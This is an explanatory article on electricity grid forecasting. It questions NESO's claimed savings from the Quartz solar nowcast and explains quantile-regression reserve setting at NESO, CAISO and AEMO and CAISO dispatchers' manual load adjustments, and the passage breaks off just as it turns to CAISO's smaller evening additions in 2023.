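Open Climate Fix attributes its figure of £30 million a year to lower "imbalance costs". NESO says savings of about £30 million are already being delivered and expects up to £150 million a year by 2035. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's close-down report, gives two calculations. In one, Quartz saves up to £30 million by reducing reserve by up to 96 MW. In the other, it saves over £40 million by cutting the demand forecast error by 8%.

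**The £40 million.** This figure relies on a rule of thumb in the 2018 plan, which gives no derivation. National Grid wrote that a lasting 10 MW cut in the daily demand error "could result in" a £20 million cut in annual balancing costs. In the close-down report, NESO changed "could result in" to "resulted in". If the cut applies in every hour of the year:

10 MW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 MWh

£20 million ÷ 87,600 MWh = £228 per MWh

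Wholesale electricity cost roughly £50 per megawatt-hour at the time, so under the rule, each megawatt-hour of avoided error is worth more than four times that. Emergency balancing can cost that much, but most small errors don't need it.

The total also looks too high. The 2018 targets imply an average past error of about 690 MW. At £20 million for every 10 MW, removing all of it would save £1.38 billion, but National Grid put the whole balancing bill for 2017–18 at about £960 million. The rule could still hold for the first 10 MW of improvement if large errors cost disproportionately more. If the cost rises with the square of the error, for example, removing all of it would save £690 million, which is still 72% of a bill that also covers relieving congestion and other services.

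NESO's inputs also don't match its result. Under the rule, £40 million corresponds to a 20 MW reduction in error, but NESO describes the reduction as "many tens of MW". An 8% cut in July 2025's error of 584 MW would be 47 MW, worth £93 million under the same rule. The rule is so rough that the higher figure isn't more credible than the lower one.

Saving 96 MW of reserve in every hour of the year comes to 841,000 MWh, so the £30 million estimate values reserve at about £36 per megawatt per hour. NESO's draft strategy implies a much lower value. In it, NESO estimates that adjusting reserve to expected conditions, known as dynamic reserve setting, could cut average reserve by 400 MW and save £2.5 million a month, or £30 million a year. At that rate, a 96 MW cut would save only £7.2 million a year.

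The two estimates may assume different reserve prices, or someone may have credited Quartz with the saving from the whole method. NESO doesn't publish enough of either calculation to tell.

The 96 MW probably comes from a test by the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy. Kalair (2024), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, retrained six reserve models on past data, replacing the system operator's solar forecasts with Open Climate Fix's. With single-number forecasts, there was little or no benefit. With forecast ranges as well, the results were mixed:

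| Reserve model | Extra reserve saved (MW) | Half-hours with too little reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, 6 hours ahead | 85 | Rose from 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Upward, set at 11 a.m. the day before | 98 | Rose from 1.1% to 1.3% |
| Upward, set at 8 a.m. the day before | No result: model did not select the new forecasts | No result |
| Downward, 6 hours ahead | −35 | No change |
| Downward, set at 11 a.m. the day before | −9 | No change |
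| Downward, set at 8 a.m. the day before | −51 | No change |

Upward reserve covers a shortage and downward reserve covers a surplus. The target was for reserve to fall short in 0.3% of half-hours, so the two models that saved reserve also moved further from that target. An increase of 0.2 percentage points means about 35 more half-hours a year with too little upward reserve.

The extra risk may explain the whole 85 MW saving. When Kalair added data on the carbon intensity of electricity to the same six-hour model, reserve fell by about 200 MW, but the share of half-hours with too little reserve rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. Kalair attributed the 200 MW saving to this extra risk. At the same rate, a rise from 0.6% to 0.8% would save about 100 MW without any improvement in the forecast.

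The saving was only 64 MW when this model was given the solar output that PV_Live later estimated. In principle, a forecast should not help more than knowing the actual output, so some of the 85 MW saving probably reflects chance differences between trained models. Kalair warns that adding or removing inputs can change the final model considerably. The more useful finding is that the forecast ranges helped somewhat, while more accurate single-figure forecasts did not.

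Open Climate Fix also claims a saving of 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Dividing that by 841,000 MWh gives 0.36 tonnes per MWh, close to what a gas-fired power station emits. The estimate therefore seems to assume that each megawatt of avoided reserve also avoids a megawatt of gas generation, day and night. Much reserve capacity stands ready without generating, so the real saving is probably smaller.

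**The £30 million in imbalance costs.** Open Climate Fix's co-founder had earlier estimated what all of Britain's day-ahead solar forecast errors cost. Dan Travers (2023), in *Impact of PV forecasting errors*, made forecasts for more than 20,000 solar systems. Travers assumed that owners sold the forecast output a day ahead and then traded the difference at the real-time price. In simplified form:

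average cost = typical error × typical price difference × correlation between them

The price difference here is between the day-ahead and real-time markets. With a typical error of 500 MW, a typical price difference of £40 per MWh and Travers's correlation of 13.5% (ignoring its sign), the errors cost £2,700 an hour. With zero correlation, gains and losses would cancel on average. An improvement that removes only errors unrelated to the price difference therefore saves no money in this market, even if it lowers MAE.

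Travers put the total cost at £24.7 million a year. A better forecast can remove only part of that cost, so on those figures it could not have saved £30 million. The two estimates may not cover the same things, because Britain has added solar panels since Travers made his estimate and Travers left out the cost of reserve. Travers also expected the cost to grow about fivefold by 2035, and NESO projects the same growth for the saving from Quartz.

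The project's success criteria included a "measured change in balancing costs & CO2 emissions". The close-down report gives only estimates, and the benefits entry on NESO's project page reads "Not required". Neither organisation appears to have published a saving measured after the control room began using Quartz.

NESO points out that it is difficult to separate the effect of a better forecast from other influences on cost. But it plans to run some older forecasting methods alongside their replacements for a time, so it could put both forecasts through the same reserve calculation each day and price the difference. That would be much better evidence than a rule of thumb from 2018.

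### Comparing with no forecast and a perfect one

A good way to test a forecast's value is to compare how the same system performs with no forecast, with the real forecast and with perfect knowledge of what will happen. *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026) did this for a community microgrid, a small local grid with its own energy supply. A learned controller saved A$2,440 a year without demand forecasts, A$2,766 with them and A$3,055 with perfect ones. The real forecasts therefore delivered 53% of the extra savings that perfect forecasts would have.

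Despite that respectable percentage, the forecasts saved only an extra A$326 a year, or 33 cents per household, before the cost of running them. The controller already achieved most of its savings without them. A national control room makes far more expensive decisions, so this amount doesn't apply there, but the same comparison would show how much money a better forecast could still save.

### Training a forecast on cost

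Some researchers train forecasting models on the cost of the decisions their forecasts lead to, a method called decision-focused learning. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model makes a forecast, and a scheduling program uses it to schedule power stations. The software then calculates what that schedule would have cost given actual demand and output, and adjusts the model to lower that cost instead of the forecast error.

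In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, Manoharan (2026) tested this on European data at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation. In a model of the German grid, training on cost rather than accuracy reduced costs by 2.82%, even though the energy score, which extends CRPS to several places at once, was 18.5% worse. On a grid covering nine countries, the saving was 3.31%, rising to 5.19% with twice as much wind and solar.

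In another test, Manoharan kept cost in the training and gradually increased the weight on accuracy. The energy score improved by 12%, but costs changed by less than 0.1%, with no steady trend. This single run shows only that greater accuracy had little effect on costs once a model was already learning from them.

The savings may be smaller in a real control room. Manoharan modelled one decision at a time, without power-station start-ups, reserve purchases or ramp limits, and assumed wind and solar output one standard deviation below the average forecast, however the forecast was trained. Some of the gain may come from learning a better safety margin, which a system operator could get by planning on a different percentile of an ordinary forecast. Manoharan reports that a study by Zhou and colleagues, which included reserve and later corrections, found savings of only 0.80–2.02%.

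The gain can be much larger when the system has little flexibility. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training the forecasting model to minimize cost reduced a microgrid's costs by 3.78% in normal conditions and 30.60% when grid limits were tight. This training also nearly eliminated cuts in supply. But the microgrid could not revise its day-ahead plan, whereas a control room corrects its plan all day.

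Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, tested five versions of the method on battery trading in India's day-ahead market. Over 1,158 days, a simple average of three ordinary statistical forecasts earned more than any of the five versions. It beat the best version by about 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge.

Their explanation also shows why such forecasts are hard to reuse. A battery buys and sells almost the same amount of energy, so its profit depends mainly on price differences between hours. Training on profit therefore does little to correct a forecast that is too high all day. After a short training run, the forecast price level was off by about 2,450 rupees per MWh, nearly a quarter of the market's price cap. The forecast could still lead to good trades, but it would mislead anyone who needed the price itself.

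A sensible correction can make a forecast more accurate but lead to a worse decision. In an example from Mukherjee and Panda, a battery can buy at 5 and sell at 10, with trading costs of 4, for a profit of 1. The forecast prices are 7 and 14, and the difference of 7 exceeds the trading costs, so the battery trades. If the operator lowers the second forecast price to the market cap of 10, the mean squared error falls from 10 to 2. But the forecast difference is then 3, which is less than the trading costs, so the battery stays idle and misses the profit.

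A solar forecast trained to minimize operating costs could mislead the people who use it. Suppose the central forecast is 12 GW, but the model gives 10.7 GW because shortages are expensive. Reserve staff who don't know this might subtract another 1.3 GW for safety, and the operator would then pay for the same margin twice. Traders who read the published figure would also expect too little solar power.

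A forecast trained on cost is also harder to audit. If an ordinary forecast is 1.3 GW too low every day, staff know that something is wrong. Here the gap might be deliberate, and staff would have to rerun the scheduling program with the costs used in training to find out. If fuel prices then changed, the forecast might need retraining even though the weather and the solar panels behaved as before.

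A system operator can avoid much of this by keeping an unbiased forecast with a range and choosing the percentile separately. Training on cost can help more where network limits and decisions in different hours interact, because no single percentile is right in those cases, but they are also the hardest to train on. According to Xu and Teng, most studies have used very small test grids or left out the network. Their own demonstration, which they believe is the first of its kind at that size, covered 24 hours on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, whereas PVNet alone forecasts 317 regions of Britain.

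## How is forecast uncertainty turned into reserve?

A control room can use a model's estimate of how wrong tomorrow's forecast might be to adjust how much reserve it buys, without a dispatcher judging each forecast. NESO, CAISO and AEMO have all turned to quantile regression, a method that estimates how large an error could plausibly get in given conditions. In British tests, errors exceeded the estimated limits more often than intended. The limits are least reliable on days unlike those in the training data.

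### A fixed amount or one that varies

Suppose a system operator has records of 400 past half-hours, 300 calm and 100 windy, and wants enough reserve to cover 95% of them. The error is actual net demand minus forecast net demand, so a positive error means a shortage.

| Error larger than | Calm half-hours (of 300) | Windy half-hours (of 100) | All (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 15 | 45 | 60 |
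| 1,200 MW | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 1,800 MW | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A fixed rule requires 1,200 MW, because 20 of the 400 errors (5%) are larger than that. But 19 of those 20 shortages come in windy half-hours. If the operator instead holds 600 MW in calm weather and 1,800 MW in windy weather, there are still 20 shortages, and the average reserve is:

(300 × 600 + 100 × 1,800) ÷ 400 = 900 MW

The operator saves 300 MW on average without any improvement in the forecast itself.

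Britain has traditionally used something close to the fixed rule. According to ESO (2024), as NESO was then called, staff drew up reserve tables from three years of data before each clock change, and the company approved them internally. For the rest of the season, the main requirement varied only with the time of day and the type of day, so it was the same on a stormy Tuesday as on a still one, although a separate table covered wind.

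### Quantile regression step by step

Dividing the weather into calm and windy is crude. Quantile regression replaces the two groups with a formula:

1. Collect past forecast errors, along with the conditions known when each forecast was made, such as the forecast wind output.
2. Choose a risk level. At 95%, one error in twenty should exceed the limit.
3. Write the limit as a formula, such as a + b × forecast wind in GW.
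4. Score the formula on every past half-hour with pinball loss, which at this level penalises a megawatt of shortage 19 times as heavily as a megawatt of excess.
5. Adjust a and b until the total penalty is as low as possible. About 5% of the past errors then lie above the limit.
6. Put tomorrow's forecast wind into the formula.

If the fit gives a = 300 and b = 100, the requirement is 600 MW when forecast wind is 3 GW and 1,800 MW when it is 15 GW. With net demand forecast at 23 GW on the windy day, the control room would prepare for up to 24.8 GW. An ordinary regression would not help set reserve because it estimates the average error, which is close to zero in any weather if the forecast is unbiased.

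The amount of reserve depends heavily on the chosen risk level. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, covering 95% of them takes about 1,640 MW of reserve, 97.5% takes 1,960 MW and 99.7% takes 2,750 MW. AEMO uses the 95% level, CAISO 97.5% and NESO 99.7%, for different purposes.

### NESO's dynamic reserve setting

NESO's version replaces the simple formula with gradient-boosted trees. Kalair and three colleagues at the Smith Institute described the prototype in March 2022. The prototype has a separate model for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours. By 11 a.m. each day, the models calculate the recommended reserve for every half-hour from 5 a.m. the next day to 5 a.m. the day after.

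The models learn from a total error, which combines errors in demand, wind and interconnector flows with power stations' failures to provide the capacity they declared. As with regional solar forecasts, adding separate limits overstates the reserve needed. Suppose wind and demand errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 500 MW. Covering 99.7% of each separately takes 2 × 1,370 = 2,740 MW, but covering 99.7% of their sum takes about 1,940 MW.

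National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022) lists the most useful inputs, including the average forecast wind speed, how much it varies across the country, the expected output of local wind and solar as a share of capacity, and the previous day's demand. Cleaning the data took two-thirds of the project's time.

Kalair and colleagues compared the four-hour model with the system operator's existing method:

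| | Existing method | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall when short | 744 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |
| Average reserve recommended | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |

Over a year, 2.66% is about 466 half-hours and 0.43% is about 75. The comparison somewhat favours the model. The two methods used different definitions of the error, and the model's developers chose their test days at random from the same years as the training days, so a test day in a stormy week could have had training days on either side of it. The existing method set its levels from earlier years, and its record got worse from 2018 to 2021. A fairer test would train the model on data up to a set date and score it only on later days.

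In this test, the existing and dynamic methods recommended almost the same average reserve, so the benefit of the dynamic method was fewer and smaller shortfalls. NESO now expects fewer shortfalls as well as the 400 MW cut in average reserve described earlier, which is worth £2.5 million a month. That saving could come from a later version of the model, better inputs, or comparison with a more cautious fixed rule than the one in force in 2021. Better solar forecasts might cut reserve further. In the backtest that NESO cites, the reduction was up to 96 MW per half-hour.

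#### Who accepts the recommendation?

According to National Grid ESO, control-room engineers would not work with a model whose recommendations were unexplained, so each recommendation comes with a breakdown of how the inputs raised or lowered it. For 6:30 p.m. on 2 June 2021, the model started from a baseline of 3,553 MW. Forecast output from local wind farms added 473 MW, the time of day subtracted 114 MW, and other inputs brought the total to 3,995 MW. Engineers responded well to these breakdowns. They can help an engineer spot an absurd input, such as strong wind on a calm day, but they are not evidence that 3,995 MW is enough.

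People also choose the level of risk. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* says experts can vary it to suit the situation. The published descriptions call the model's output a recommendation but don't name anyone who has to approve it each day.

The system operator began buying reserve at day-ahead auctions in March 2024 without using the model to set the amount. ESO planned to start with a flat 400 MW of upward and 400 MW of downward reserve for every half-hour, then move to a fixed daily pattern, and only later to amounts that followed the model. It would decide when to increase the volumes based partly on competition in the auctions and feedback from the control room. In November 2025 NESO still described the method as "currently being operationalised", so the £2.5 million a month is best read as a forecast.

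The original models also treat Britain as a single area. Spare capacity in Scotland can't cover a shortage in London if the lines between them are congested. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* describes a follow-on project to recommend reserve for smaller areas.

### CAISO's ramping and imbalance reserves

CAISO applies quantile regression to net load, its term for net demand, to set the requirements for two products. The flexible ramping product covers changes between the forecasts used in the 15-minute and five-minute markets. Imbalance reserves cover changes over the longer gap between the day-ahead and 15-minute markets.

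For imbalance reserves, the regression estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the error for each hour, according to ESIG (2024). If these are −1,500 and +2,000 MW, the requirement is 1,500 MW of downward and 2,000 MW of upward reserve. Power plants bid to supply this reserve, as CAISO's *Imbalance Reserve Requirements Data on OASIS* (2025) explains, and the market buys it for each participating grid area every hour. The model's output therefore feeds into purchases much more directly than it did at NESO's first auctions.

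Until February 2023, CAISO set the requirement for its ramping product with the histogram method, which took percentiles of the errors from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays, or 20 weekend days. The replacement, "mosaic" quantile regression, first fits separate curves that relate extreme errors in demand, wind and solar to the forecast of each. It then combines the results into a single predictor, the mosaic variable, and fits the net load error to it. If the fitted coefficient is 0.5 and the mosaic variable is 1,000 MW, the requirement is 500 MW.

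CAISO argued for the change because the new regression covered errors about as often as the histogram with less reserve on average (Zhou (2022), in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*). CAISO's own market monitor rebuilt the model and found little difference between the two methods (Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*). The histogram was slightly more reliable, and the regression required slightly less reserve. Only 35% of the regression's coefficients for the main 15-minute product were statistically different from zero. Jeong also found that CAISO had chosen the model using data calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval.

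When the weather has no measurable link to the size of the errors, quantile regression gives almost the same result as the histogram, but it takes more computing and is less predictable for market participants. Jeong recommended that CAISO consider going back to the histogram until it had a better model. That is reasonable for forecasts a few minutes ahead, but it applies less to day-ahead reserves, because the weather has much more time to depart from the forecast. Jeong also recommended separate models for the different horizons.

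CAISO kept the regression. By June 2024 it had changed how the model treats different types of day and was planning to revise the historical sample (Matsunobu, *Adapting probabilistic forecasts based on conditions*, 2024). In tests for imbalance reserves in February 2025, two alternative ways of choosing the sample gave mixed results, and coverage in several grid areas fell below the 97.5% target (CAISO, *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary*, 2025).

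### AEMO's forecast uncertainty measure

AEMO uses quantile regression to decide when to warn the market that reserves are low. It declares a lack of reserve when the probability of having to cut off customers is "more than remote". This rule is set out in *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* by AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules. A declaration can lead generators to offer more capacity and AEMO to call on emergency reserve contracts, but it doesn't buy any reserve by itself.

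AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define the forecast uncertainty measure as the number of megawatts that the error in a region's forecast surplus should stay within 95% of the time. The inputs include forecast temperature, sunshine, wind and solar output, the current error in the demand forecast, and the time. AEMO retrains the model every quarter, typically on five years of data. The measure covers the next 72 hours and helps set two of the three warning levels:

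- **LOR1:** forecast reserves are below the uncertainty measure or the combined loss of the two largest sources of supply, whichever is greater.
- **LOR2:** forecast reserves are below the uncertainty measure or the loss of the single largest source, whichever is greater.
- **LOR3:** forecast reserves are zero or less.

Suppose a region has forecast reserves of 1,000 MW, its largest source supplies 700 MW and its two largest together supply 1,200 MW. With an uncertainty measure of 900 MW, AEMO would declare LOR1. If a forecast of hotter weather raised the measure to 1,100 MW, AEMO would declare LOR2, even though forecast reserves were still 1,000 MW.

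Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% causes false alarms and could lead AEMO to activate costly reserve contracts. The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, also warns in its *Submission in response to the AEMO's ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) that unnecessary declarations add substantially to bills.

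The cost is real, but if forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, the error at a 50% level is about zero. The uncertainty measure would then never exceed the largest source of supply, and AEMO would in effect stop counting forecast uncertainty. A level of 80% or 90% would be a more natural compromise.

AEMO adopted quantile regression in June 2024, mainly to stop depending on an outside company's software. AEMO's draft *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) compared the new model with the old one on forecasts from 2023. With the new model, the uncertainty measure would have triggered LOR2 on eight fewer days in New South Wales and five fewer in South Australia. On 26 June 2023, the old model would have triggered it for 21 half-hours in South Australia and the new one for none. Most of the differences were in forecasts made two or more days ahead, and AEMO judged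 them immaterial. These counts show how far the models agree, but not whether 95% of errors stayed within either model's limit.

In the final report, AEMO kept the 95% level and deferred the question to a wider review. That review ended in July 2026. AEMO aims to bring in new guidelines on 31 March 2027, after running the new system alongside the old one (AEMO, *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project*, 2026).

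### How often do the limits hold?

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast range. Kalair and colleagues reported these results for one division of their data into training and test days:

| Lead time | Errors that should exceed the limit | Errors that did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.3% | 0.41% |
| 24 hours | 0.3% | 0.71% |
| 4 hours | 1% | 1.30% |
| 24 hours | 1% | 1.56% |

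The limits were too low in every row, especially at the longest lead time and the strictest level. A constant reserve came slightly closer to the intended coverage but was larger on average. NESO could compensate for the low limits by aiming for a higher percentile than it needs, and Kalair and colleagues advised more work on this.

Shortfalls also tend to cluster. The model applies the 1-in-365 risk to half-hours rather than days, so it allows 48 half-hours with a shortfall each year, which could be spread out or all fall on the same day. Many of the model's ten largest shortfalls were in adjacent half-hours, which fits a single missed storm or heatwave better than several unrelated causes. The system operator instead measures risk by counting events, each of which may last several half-hours.

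Extreme percentiles also depend on very little data. CAISO's regression uses 180 days, which gives about 514 observations for a given weekday hour and 205 for a weekend hour. Only 2.5% of these lie beyond the limit, so Jeong puts the effective sample at about 13 observations for weekdays and 5 for weekends. Even these few are not independent, because each day supplies about four observations from the same hour, and all five weekend observations could come from two Saturdays.

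Good average coverage can hide failure on rare days. A 95% limit can fail in half the half-hours on the five strangest days of the year and still meet its target if it fails in 4.4% of half-hours on the other 360 days. The error on a strange day may also be larger than any in the records, and boosted trees like NESO's can't extrapolate, so the recommended reserve will probably be too small.

CAISO's fitted curves can fail in the opposite direction, by requiring too much reserve. Suppose a curve gives a requirement of 100 + 2 × (demand − 25)² MW, with demand in GW, and demand in the sample never exceeded 35 GW. The requirement is 300 MW at 35 GW and 900 MW at 45 GW, but no past day supports the second figure. Jeong saw the model produce extremely large requirements in summer, when demand forecasts lay far outside the sample. Too much reserve is safer than too little but can be expensive.

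### Floors, caps and human judgement

AEMO's most useful safeguard is comparing forecast reserves with the largest source of supply. AEMO declares LOR2 if losing that source would exhaust the reserves, however small the uncertainty measure gets.

AEMO also caps the measure to stop a software fault from setting off absurd warnings. In New South Wales the cap is 759 MW half an hour ahead, 2,123 MW a day ahead and 2,652 MW from two days ahead. The cap applies whether a high value comes from a fault or an exceptional day, so it could cut off a correct warning.

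The limit on how fast the measure can change poses a similar problem. In New South Wales, the measure for a half-hour less than about 18 hours away can rise by only 19 MW from one calculation to the next. Suppose AEMO recalculates it every half-hour, and 12 hours before the evening peak a new weather forecast should raise it by 600 MW. The 24 remaining calculations could add at most 24 × 19 = 456 MW. The measure can fall much faster, by up to 142 MW at a time in the last six hours, which makes sense because uncertainty normally shrinks as the evening approaches. Staff can decide not to declare a shortage if the software is clearly wrong or the shortfall will soon pass, but they have to publish the reason.

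CAISO relies more on changing the percentile. In 2023 it planned to use the imbalance reserve method as a guide on days without extreme weather, and to develop a way to change the percentile when the weather was extreme (Motley, 2023, in *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty, RUC Uncertainty and Imbalance Reserve Requirements*). By that December, staff adding capacity by hand to the day-ahead plan aimed for the 50th, 75th or 97.5th percentile, depending on conditions such as the weather and the state of the wider western grid. In Matsunobu's example, they aimed for the 97.5th percentile during a cold spell across the West in January 2024, and for the 75th in the days afterwards.

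Setting the reserve at a higher percentile of forecast errors helps, but most of those errors come from ordinary days. If they have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, moving from the 75th to the 97.5th percentile raises the reserve from about 670 to 1,960 MW. If the standard deviation in a severe cold spell is 2,000 MW, that reserve covers only about 84% of errors. Covering 97.5% would take 3,920 MW, so someone would have to add 1,960 MW to the model's figure.

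## When do operators override a forecast, and does it help?

Dispatchers in California routinely change the demand forecast before CAISO's market software uses it. In 2025 they added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute market's forecast between 6 and 7 p.m. CAISO calls this load conformance or imbalance conformance, and its market monitor reports on it every year. The size of the adjustments is well documented, but there is much less data on whether they help.

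### How a manual load adjustment works

CAISO's software buys enough power to meet the demand forecast, using the cheapest offers that the network can carry. If the forecast is 30,000 MW and a dispatcher adds 500 MW, the software buys 30,500 MW. The dispatcher could instead wait for the software to finish and then instruct particular power stations to produce more. FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2019) approved written rules for manual adjustment, partly because adjusting the forecast reduces the need for such instructions and the extra payments they involve. NV Energy, a Nevada utility that takes part in CAISO's real-time market, also said that without adjustment, a wrong forecast may lead the software to move generators one way while a dispatcher is telling them to go the other.

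Dispatchers can enter a different adjustment for each stage of the market. The hour-ahead market schedules imports and exports, the 15-minute market can bring more generators online as the hour approaches, and the 5-minute market sets the final targets. But dispatchers usually use almost the same adjustment in the 15-minute market as in the hour-ahead market.

CAISO's operating manual lists the usual reasons for an adjustment. Demand may differ from the forecast, or the weather may change faster than the forecast does. But many of the reasons concern supply:

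- Wind and solar farms produce more or less than expected.
- A power station or line fails, and the outage system doesn't yet show it.
- A new generator is testing its equipment.
- A pumped-storage plant departs from its day-ahead schedule.

Suppose a demand forecast of 30,000 MW is exactly right, but solar farms are producing 500 MW less than the software assumes. A dispatcher can get the right amount of power by adding 500 MW to the demand forecast, even though the adjusted forecast will then be 500 MW higher than actual demand. An adjustment therefore does not prove that the dispatcher distrusts the demand forecast or that the forecast was wrong.

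### The evening pattern

Operators began making large additions to the forecast during the morning and evening ramps in 2017, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). The evening addition averaged more than 800 MW in 2018. In its highest hour, it reached about 1,800 MW in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 1,400 MW in 2025. The morning addition peaked at about 770 MW in 2025.

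In the 5-minute market, the average adjustment peaked at only about 430 MW in the same evening hour, and it has hardly changed since 2023. If dispatchers had expected demand to be 1,400 MW above the forecast, they would have had to keep most of that addition in the final dispatch, unless the later forecast had already risen to include it. A simpler explanation is that they want extra power plants and imports available when the sun sets, and then use only what they need. The monitor lists spare ramping capacity as one purpose of the adjustments, which supports this explanation.

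Some of the largest additions came on unusual days. On 14 and 15 March 2025, dispatchers added 2,500 MW or more in the middle of the day, when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening additions came in late May, during a short, record-breaking heatwave.

Dispatchers elsewhere in the West adjust forecasts too. CAISO (2018) told FERC that the practice was common to all the bodies that balance grids. The data from April to June 2018 show how much it varied:

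| | Share of 15-minute intervals adjusted | Share of 5-minute intervals adjusted | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO | 53% | 73% | 1–2% of demand |
| Other areas in its real-time market | 0–88% | 27–74% | 1–4% of demand |

CAISO didn't stand out in that table, but the monitor calls it an outlier in 2025 for both the size and the frequency of its adjustments in the 15-minute market. Most areas make their larger adjustments in the 5-minute market, which suggests that they are mainly correcting imbalances they can already see. The exceptions are CAISO and the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest.

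### Insurance or a hidden fault?

Dispatchers have to keep the grid within mandatory reliability standards regardless of the forecast. A model trained on demand has no information about a generator that failed ten minutes ago, and its developers aren't accountable for the consequences. Six Cities, a group of Southern California municipal utilities, told FERC that dispatchers make adjustments in response to changes in generation and transmission as well as errors in the demand forecast. On this view, a dispatcher who adds 1,000 MW on an evening when it isn't needed may still have taken a reasonable precaution, since most precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

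Critics accept that dispatchers need this power but object to how predictable its use has become. Powerex (2019), the trading arm of the Canadian utility BC Hydro, argued that corrections for random errors should be infrequent, limited in size and hard to predict. California's were large and upward at the same hours each day. Powerex suspected that they were "masking" faults in the market's design or gaps in its information. Powerex sells electricity to California, so it has an interest in how CAISO sets prices, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

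A regular error is also the easiest kind for a model to learn. If the forecast were 1,400 MW too low every evening, CAISO could remove most of the error by retraining the model or adding a constant. If the forecast isn't too low, the dispatcher's addition is in effect a purchase of reserve, which CAISO could make openly and in an amount that others can check. Either way, having a dispatcher enter a similar number every evening is a poor long-term arrangement. CAISO partly agreed in 2018, when its plans for reducing manual changes included better renewable forecasts, improvements to its flexible ramping product and an automated adjustment tool.

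CAISO requires dispatchers to log every adjustment, and it collects data on their reasons and the alternatives they considered, which would allow a fair test of whether the adjustments help. Adjustments that correct a known error, such as an unreported outage, should bring the forecast closer to what the grid actually needed. Adjustments made as insurance need a different test, comparing the cost of the extra capacity with the shortages it prevented. The monitor's chapter on real-time adjustments covers their size and their effect on prices, but it includes neither test. In 2026 a market participant, TEA, was still asking for analysis of what drives the adjustments and how they affect the market, according to CAISO (2026).

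### Effects on prices and trade

When dispatchers add more to the 15-minute forecast than to the 5-minute one, companies that supply customers buy the extra power at the 15-minute price and sell it back at the 5-minute price. In the evening the 15-minute price is usually higher, partly because of the adjustment. In 2025, the 15-minute adjustment was about 970 MW larger than the 5-minute one between 6 and 7 p.m. If the 15-minute price were $10 per megawatt-hour higher than the 5-minute price, these companies would lose about $9,700 in that hour, or about $3.5 million if it happened every evening for a year.

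The adjustments explain only part of the price difference. In the summer of 2023, CAISO also limited transfers from neighbouring areas in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets but not in the 5-minute market. Hildebrandt (2024), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, identifies this as another major cause.

A higher forecast also increases imports and leaves less power for export. This helps California when supplies are tight but puts its neighbours at some disadvantage. Powerex raised a related concern about the test CAISO uses to check that each area in its real-time market has enough flexible capacity of its own. If the test uses a forecast that is too low for California, CAISO can pass and still rely on other areas' power stations in the evening.

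#### The limiter

Since 2012, CAISO's software has included a limiter that stops some adjustments from causing a false shortage price. For example, a dispatcher with 30 minutes to correct an imbalance might enter the full 500 MW at once. If power stations can raise their output by only 300 MW in the next interval, the software calculates a 200 MW shortfall. Without the limiter, the price would rise to $1,000 per megawatt-hour, even though the grid doesn't need the other 200 MW yet.

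For a shortage, the software calculates:

test value = change in shortfall − change in adjustment + any positive value carried over from the previous interval

Here the value is 200 − 500 = −300. A negative value triggers the limiter, so the last accepted offer sets the price instead. If the adjustment then stays at 500 MW and a 40 MW shortfall appears later, the value is 40 − 0 = 40. The limiter stays off and the price rises to $1,000, because the dispatcher's latest change can't have caused the shortfall.

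Powerex pointed out that the limiter changes the price but not the instructions to power stations. Its formula also gives the same result whether or not the dispatcher was right, so it changes the price even if the grid really did need all 500 MW at once and the shortage was genuine. Powerex and another power seller, NRG, argued that this holds prices down when flexible power stations are most valuable. NRG cited an estimate by CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee that an earlier version of the limiter had lowered real-time prices by about $5 per megawatt-hour over three months in 2016.

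CAISO's market monitor expected the revised limiter, which triggers less often, to have little effect on average prices in California, because the last accepted offer was often close to $1,000 anyway. It expected a larger effect elsewhere. In the Arizona Public Service area, for example, average 15-minute prices in 2018 would have been 11% higher with the revised limiter.

FERC sided with CAISO, reasoning that the limiter should act only when the extra supply isn't needed in that interval. FERC (2020) later denied NRG's request for rehearing. CAISO had said it planned to switch the limiter off in about two years, once dispatchers had better tools. Its May 2026 manual still describes how the limiter works.

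### What happened when dispatchers added less

For about two months from late May 2023, CAISO's dispatchers made much smaller evening additions in the hour-ahead market. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the additions are necessary.

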